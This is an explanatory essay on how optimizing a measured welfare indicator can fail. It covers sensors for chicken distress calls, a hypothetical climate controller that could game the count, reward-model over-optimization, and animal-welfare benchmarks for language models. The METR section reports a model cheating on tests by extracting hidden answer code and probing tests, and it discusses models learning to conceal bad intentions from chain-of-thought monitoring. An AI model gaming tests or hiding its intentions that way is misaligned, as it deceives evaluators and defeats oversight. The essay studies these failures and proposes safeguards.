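Teaching pigs to press a panel for straw takes time, but a microphone can record a shed full of chickens day and night. Researchers use machine learning to count calls in these recordings and to measure movement or facial expression from video. A farm could send these measurements to a second program that controls the heating, lights and feeders, and reward that program when the measurements improve. The program could then learn to improve the measurements without improving the animals' welfare, as a farmer might when preparing for an audit.

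### What machines can read

One program recognises the calls of broiler chickens. Its developers recorded ten male chicks between 1 and 36 days of age and sorted 2,559 recordings by hand into distress calls, short peeps, warbles, "pleasure notes" and other calls. *Influence of age, time of day, and environmental changes on vocalization patterns* (Soster de Carvalho, Grzywalski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program identified distress calls with 97.1% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, was 91.1%. *A Narrative Review on Internet of Things and Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar accuracy of about 95% for programs that tell distress or hunger calls from normal ones.

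These percentages measure how often the program's label for a sound matches the label people gave it, not how often a bird that makes a "distress call" is distressed.

Programs that assess animals' emotions from their faces depend on how well facial movements or human labels reflect what the animals feel. *Read My Ears! Horse Ear Movement Detection for Equine Affective State Assessment* (2025) describes a system that detects ear movements in videos of horses, using a coding scheme that classifies facial movements by the muscles that produce them. Other studies have linked some ear movements to pain and stress, so the system's assessments of these states are only as reliable as those studies. For dogs, *CREMD* (2026) provides a dataset with crowdsourced emotion labels. A program trained on such labels learns which dogs look unhappy to people, so if people overlook stoic dogs, the program probably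 will too.

Activity measures are easier to check because they can be compared with deaths, which can be counted without anyone guessing a label. A camera system called OpticFlock measures how much each part of the picture moves, without following individual birds. Faunalytics' *How Smart Camera Technology Can Benefit Chickens And Farmers* summarises a study of the system on two commercial farms, with 40 flocks in the European Union and 34 in the United States. Adding the camera data to the farms' own records improved predictions of deaths, and movement in the first three days helped to predict a flock's final mortality. But an average for 20,000 birds can look healthy while a few hundred are suffering. McDonald's co-sponsored the grant for the study, and the lead researcher sits on one of the company's advisory councils.

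Automatic gait monitoring seems to be rare on farms. *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* (Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa, 2022) cites a survey in which 0.2% of Italian farms had such a system, while 48.6% had one for detecting when cows were ready to breed. Broiler research has also stayed mostly in laboratories, with only a few studies on commercial farms, according to the University of Tennessee (2024). In the trial of the call recogniser, the researchers kept fewer birds per square metre than a normal farm would, so that calls would overlap less. The recogniser may be less accurate in a crowded shed.

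### The warnings of 2022

Precision livestock farming means managing animals with sensors and automatic analysis. In *Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World* (2020), Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues warned that the field's emphasis on health and productivity could come to define what welfare means on farms. Tuyttens and his co-authors extended this warning into a list of twelve threats, several of which concern measurement.

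Companies build what they can measure and sell, even when something else matters more to the animals. Testing is also weak. Independent trials existed for only 14% of the welfare sensors on sale for dairy cows, and only 23% of publications on such systems for pigs included proper validation. A program can also learn to rely on irrelevant details in its training data. For example, a student's program learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because nearly all the wolf pictures had snow.

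A program may also treat the average animal as healthy and raise an alarm only when one differs from that average. If most of the cows in a barn are uncomfortable, such a program would not flag them. Because cameras detect animals more easily against a plain background, farms might also favour bare pens.

Tuyttens and colleagues present these as possibilities and accept that the evidence for them varies. They also had little evidence of benefits to weigh against these possibilities, because few welfare systems had reached ordinary farms. Most applications for poultry were still research or pilot projects in 2026, according to the University of Georgia's summary of a review from that year.

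### Controllers in use today

A short search of research and trade publications in October 2026 found no deployed system that adjusts animals' housing to maximise a welfare score. Unpublicised ones may exist, but the published systems all have other objectives or leave the decisions to people.

Many of these systems aim for a set climate. In WATTAgNet's *AI could control poultry house variables wirelessly*, the head of a company describes a product that uses the weather forecast to reach the temperature, humidity and lighting the farmer has chosen. *Algorithm for Autonomous Management of a Poultry Farm by a Cyber-Physical System* describes a system that comes a little closer to the birds' experience. It aims for a "felt temperature" calculated from air temperature, wind, humidity and the birds' age, but not their behaviour. Amiri (2026), in *A Trans-Domain Digital Twin for Bio-Aware Control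 of Climate and Energy*, runs a simulated cattle barn using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward. The program balances climate, growth and energy use.

Other systems measure welfare but do not act on the result. CPIF's *Poultry welfare robot could augment human labor* describes a robot that runs along a rail under the ceiling, calculates an "animal welfare score" from free floor space, deaths, droppings and wet spots, and reports the score to staff. *A panting behavior-driven assessment framework for summer ventilation quality optimization* uses hens' panting to judge how well a house is ventilated.

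A company could combine existing parts into a controller that optimises a welfare score. According to the University of Georgia's summary, dust, noise and obstructed cameras reduce confidence in systems that act on their own readings. Better equipment would solve that problem, but it would also make it easier to reward the controller for the wrong thing.

### A hypothetical chicken house

A hypothetical AI controller sets the lights, heaters, fans and feeders in a house of 25,000 broilers. It earns more reward when microphones record fewer seconds of distress calls per minute. No one has specified how it should lower that number.

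Distress calls are a sensible indicator to start with. Chicks make them when they are alone or cold, and researchers have used anti-anxiety drugs and antidepressants to help link the calls to bad feelings. Herborn, McElligott and colleagues (2020), in *Spectral entropy of early-life distress calls as an iceberg indicator*, recorded 12 commercial flocks on one farm during their first four days. Flocks that called more on the fourth day later had more deaths and lower weights at 32 days. The sample is small and comes from a single farm, but few indicators have even this much support from working farms.

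The controller could lower the count in many ways.

| Action | Why the count might fall | Likely effect on the birds |
|---|---|---|
| Warm a cold house | Chilled chicks stop calling | They are more comfortable |
| Fill the feeders and light them well | Hungry chicks find food sooner | They are less hungry |
| Keep the house dark for longer | Resting birds call less | They sleep, but then lose time to eat, walk and explore |
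| Startle the birds with sudden changes of light | Frightened birds may fall silent | They are afraid |
| Release feed only when the house is quiet | Birds may learn not to call | Hungry birds wait longer |
| Run the fans harder | Noise hides some calls from the program | They get more noise and perhaps a chill |
| Warm the end farthest from the microphones | Birds move out of range | They crowd together |
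| Let weak birds die | Dead birds do not call | They suffer first |

The farmer hoped for the first two actions, and the controller might well find them. Herborn and colleagues found that, on the second and third days, chicks called more when they huddled in large clusters, which can be a sign of cold.

But the controller may reduce distress calls more by cutting the hours of light. In the trial by Soster de Carvalho and colleagues, broilers in unheated pens without platforms made distress calls for 16.7 seconds a minute at midday in their last weeks, and for 5.5 seconds a minute at night. For simplicity, suppose the hypothetical birds call for 15 seconds a minute in the light and 5 in the dark, and have 18 hours of light a day. The average is then 12.5 seconds a minute. If the controller finds and corrects a cold spot, daytime calling falls to 14 and the average to 11.75, a reduction of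 6%. If it cuts the light to 12 hours instead, the average falls to 10, a reduction of 20%. With two hours of light, the average would fall below 6.

The last figure is a guess, because nobody has measured how often birds call in almost constant darkness, and they might not keep to their ordinary night-time rate. Darkness may also not be what quietens them. During the trial's ten-day first phase, distress calls fell by about three quarters at night, even though for the first week the lights were off for only one hour of the night, before dawn. The birds may simply have a daily rhythm. A controller that learned only from records might therefore turn off the lights without reducing the calls, while one that experimented would find out whether darkness worked.

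Correlations in the records could also mislead a program designed to reduce calling. On the first day, Herborn and colleagues heard more calling when more chicks were eating and drinking. If the program treated feeding as the cause, it would discourage the chicks from feeding. The more likely explanation is that newly arrived chicks were hungry, thirsty and lost.

Fear may make birds quieter. *AI-Powered Vocalization Analysis in Poultry* reports a study in which laying hens called less often after a stressful event. Herborn and colleagues add that sudden shocks do not seem to trigger distress calls in chicks, perhaps because calling near a predator would be dangerous. Neither finding shows that flashing lights would quieten a house of broilers, but a controller that changed the lights at random while learning could detect such an effect if it existed.

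Fan noise could hide calls because the recogniser ignores any sound it identifies with less than 70% confidence. It also filters out background noise, which would make calls harder to hide. Machinery noise had a large effect in Herborn's recordings, though. The correlation between the researchers' sound measure and a hand count of distress calls had a magnitude of 0.42 before they removed the low frequencies and 0.88 afterwards.

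The controller would not respond to problems that leave distress calls unchanged. For ten days near the end of the Belgian trial, the researchers exposed half the birds to heat, with a target of 32°C, for six hours a day. Distress calls did not change noticeably. The researchers are unsure how much the heat affected the birds, particularly in winter and spring, so the birds may not have been suffering. If they were, the controller would get no reward for cooling them. It would also have no reason to provide the raised platforms that the trial tested. About 15% of the flock was using them at any time, but they made no difference to the calls either.

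Distress calls also became more frequent from the third week in pens with plenty of room and good care. Soster de Carvalho and colleagues suggest that the calls may sometimes express excitement that is not unpleasant. If so, the controller would be rewarded for making the birds' lives duller. Unless someone corrected the count for age, the controller would also appear to be failing as the flock aged, whatever it did.

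### Over-optimization in language models

Developers of language models have measured a similar problem. They cannot ask people to judge every answer a model gives in training, so they collect judgements of some answers and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to score well with the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which a higher score on the stand-in (here, the reward model) brings a lower score on the true goal.

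Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this stage in an artificial set-up. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could see the true score at every point. As training moved the language model further from its original behaviour, the true score rose and then fell. They measured the distance, *K*, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the more the trained model's choices differ from those of the original. The true score at first rose roughly with the square root of *K*. A simple curve with this shape is:

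true score = *a*√*K* − *bK*

With invented values of *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.25, the true score is 3 at a distance of 4, reaches its maximum of 4 at a distance of 16, and falls back to 3 at 36. At 64 it is zero, and the benefit of training is gone. A developer who watched only the reward model's score might see it rise over that whole range.

Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on people's judgements without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how much true improvement a given number of human comparisons can support under any method. A similar limit must apply in the chicken house. More training would make the controller better at lowering the count, but would not tell anyone more about what the calls mean. The farmer also has no gold score for the birds' feelings, and so could not see when their welfare had begun to fall.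 It need not fall at all, because in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case the goal keeps improving while the indicator becomes less informative.

### When the score depends on how people count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated on some tasks. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

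| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A welfare certifier would have the same problem with a farm that hid its lame cows. It could fail the farm, accept the score or drop the farm from the average, and its report on the scheme might depend more on that choice than on the cows' condition.

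This is an example of reward hacking, although METR was testing the model, not training it. It also suggests that a score can mislead even when the cheating is easy to see. METR found some reassurance in how visible the cheating was. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a task, because penalising bad intentions there could teach the model to conceal them. METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might only be better at avoiding detection. Similarly, a breeder whose pigs suddenly stopped crying would have reason to worry that they were still in distress but no longer showing it.

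OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that it did not change any conclusions as a result.

### Scoring language models on concern for animals

Some tests now score language models on how they treat animals. AnimalHarmBench, which Kanepajs and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one of the tests that examine what models write about animals. Later tests give models a task. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models each ran a pair of tractors in a simple farming game. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a small amount of fuel. All nine avoided rocks, which damage the tractor, so they understood the controls.

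When the game's instructions told models that their "morality" would count, without defining it, they drove over the animal in 0.4% to 98.8% of encounters, depending on the model. When the researchers removed that line, all six reasoning models with comparable results drove over at least 84% of the animals. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had the lowest rate with the line included, went from 0.4% to 100%.

A good score on one test was also a poor guide to the score on another. Four of the models had previously been tested as travel agents who could raise concerns about harm to animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the four on that test and worst of the four in the farming game. Brazilek and colleagues explain that the travel test measures whether a model notices a harm nobody has mentioned, while the game measures whether it will give something up to avoid an obvious harm. Four models are too few to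 show how closely the two scores are related, but the result does not support the idea that either test measures a general concern for animals.

The most relevant result for Goodhart's law came from telling two models what the researchers were measuring.

| Model | Scoring of animals hidden | Told only that it is a test | Told that animals count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.0% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
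| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.4% |

The simulated animals did much better when the models were told that the animals' welfare counted toward the score, so the target worked within the game. But the scores no longer showed a difference between two models that had behaved quite differently. A buyer who saw only those scores would learn little about how either model would treat an animal that nobody had mentioned.

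The better conduct was also narrow and easily disturbed. The instruction about morality did not significantly change how much corn the models took from a neighbour's field, perhaps because the game never presented that as a moral choice. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, raised Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%.

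All of this evidence comes from a game, and a model might behave differently if it controlled a real tractor. So far, a better score predicts better conduct when the situation and instructions are similar to the test's. Developers who trained models to score well would need to check them on tasks where animal welfare matters but the instructions don't mention it.

### How far the comparison with farms and breeding goes

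The chicken-house controller is like a farm manager under audit. It can improve the birds' lives, change how much distress they show or interfere with the count, and it will use whichever method raises its reward most easily. Training a language model is more like breeding, because it changes the dispositions of the system being tested. Rewarding the absence of visible bad behaviour may produce a model that behaves better or one that hides more of its bad behaviour, just as selecting for quiet pigs may produce pigs that are calmer or pigs that show less of their distress.

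*Large-Scale Phenotyping of Livestock Welfare in Commercial Production Systems* discusses using automatic sensors to choose breeding stock. If a company did this and bred from the birds that its microphones recorded least, the controller and the breeding programme would both be acting on the same count.

In other respects a controller is more dangerous than a manager. A farmer might think of keeping his hens in the dark but decide against it because he would feel ashamed, or because he knows what the score is for. The controller has no such reason unless someone puts it in the reward. It also learns faster than a breeder. If it made one decision every ten minutes, it would make 6,048 during the 42 days of a single flock, while a pig breeder has to wait for a new generation to see the effect of each choice. And a company could install the same program in thousands of houses, where every copy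 would make the same mistake at once, whereas farmers who game an audit do it in different ways.

But a controller is easier to supervise than a farmer. It can log every change it makes to the lights, and its owner can run a copy in a test house, forbid an action or switch it off. Turning the lights back on reverses some of the harm within minutes, whereas breeding stoicism out of a line of pigs might take generations. The hypothetical controller also has fewer ways than a manager to raise the score without improving welfare, because it can't sell the birds that call most or write false records.

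### Safeguards

Several safeguards could make a welfare controller safer. None seems to have been tested on a controller rewarded for a welfare score, so any evidence comes from related uses.

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Bar actions that change expression or sensors | Only proposed for welfare scores. Farms already use controllers with fixed limits on climate |
| Limit how far the controller optimises | Tested in artificial set-ups with language models, but only proposed for animals |
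| Keep held-out measures | In use for language models, without a controlled test. Only proposed for welfare controllers |
| Let animals operate the controls | Researchers have tested responsive equipment with pigeons. Only proposed as a check on a welfare controller |

To prevent the worst actions, a farmer could fix the hours of light, set a narrow temperature range and stop the controller from adjusting the fans to influence the microphone readings. The program could also record a minute with too much noise as missing data instead of as quiet. These limits should be built into the equipment, not given as written instructions. The *HarvestBench* results suggest that if a language model ran the house, an instruction to act morally might lose its effect when placed next to a page about ventilation.

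To restrict the controller's actions, someone has to anticipate each way it could improve the measure without improving welfare. Some useful actions are also hard to separate from harmful ones. Extra heat comforts a cold chick, but too much could make an older bird sluggish, and a sluggish bird may call less. The temperature limits would have to change with the birds' age, and if they were set too high, the controller could reduce calling by overheating the birds.

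Limiting optimization would guard against tricks that nobody has thought of. The farmer could allow only small departures from ordinary good management, or stop the training early. On the invented curve above, stopping at a distance of 4 instead of 16 still gives three quarters of the maximum benefit, so someone who doesn't know where the peak is should prefer stopping too early to stopping too late. But a small departure in one house may be a large one in another, and a controller that stays close to ordinary practice cannot correct problems that ordinary practice causes, such as crowding.

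A simulation could test the limits before any birds were involved. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) took a similar approach with simulated tomato plants, removing parts of a controller's reward to see what each contributed. Removing either of two parts lowered the average result by about one point in 162, less than half a standard deviation, so the audit provided little evidence about their importance. A simulated flock would have a deeper problem, because its designers would have to specify how the birds' feelings affect their calls, which they don't know.

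Measures withheld from the controller would reveal some of the failures. Panting would indicate heat, activity levels would indicate long hours of darkness, and a count of dead birds would show whether the house was quieter because birds had died. Tuyttens and colleagues also recommend visits by an experienced person, who may notice problems that no sensor was designed to detect. The farm should collect the withheld measures at times the controller cannot predict.

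The company could still make these measures unreliable by accident. Suppose it trains 20 versions of the controller, checks each for panting and sells the one with the lowest figure. It has then selected for low panting, even though no version was rewarded for it. To learn whether the chosen version is any good, the company needs to test it on a new flock, preferably with a new measure. OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought avoids one form of this mistake, but METR had no comparable OpenAI model trained differently, so nobody knows how much the decision helped.

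Letting the birds' choices guide the controls would remove some of the guesswork. *SMART-BARN* describes a research barn that tracks animals' movements and changes their surroundings in response. In one demonstration, pigeons wore small vibrating devices that signalled to them as they flew or walked towards different feeding sites, and feeders rewarded them for responding correctly. This tested the equipment, but the pigeons were following the researchers' signals rather than choosing their own conditions. In a chicken house, the controller could keep one area warmer and another cooler, track where the birds go and adjust the rest of the house to match the area they choose.

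A controller rewarded according to the birds' choices could manipulate those choices, for example by making the cool area unpleasantly dark, as people can in any choice test. Heavy or lame broilers may stay where they are because walking hurts, and the controller would count this as a preference. A flock also has no single preference. If 80% of the birds want the house cooler and 20% are ill and want it warmer, following the majority makes the sick birds colder. The farmer could reduce these problems by keeping what each area offers constant, leaving both areas open at all times and checking the birds that never move.
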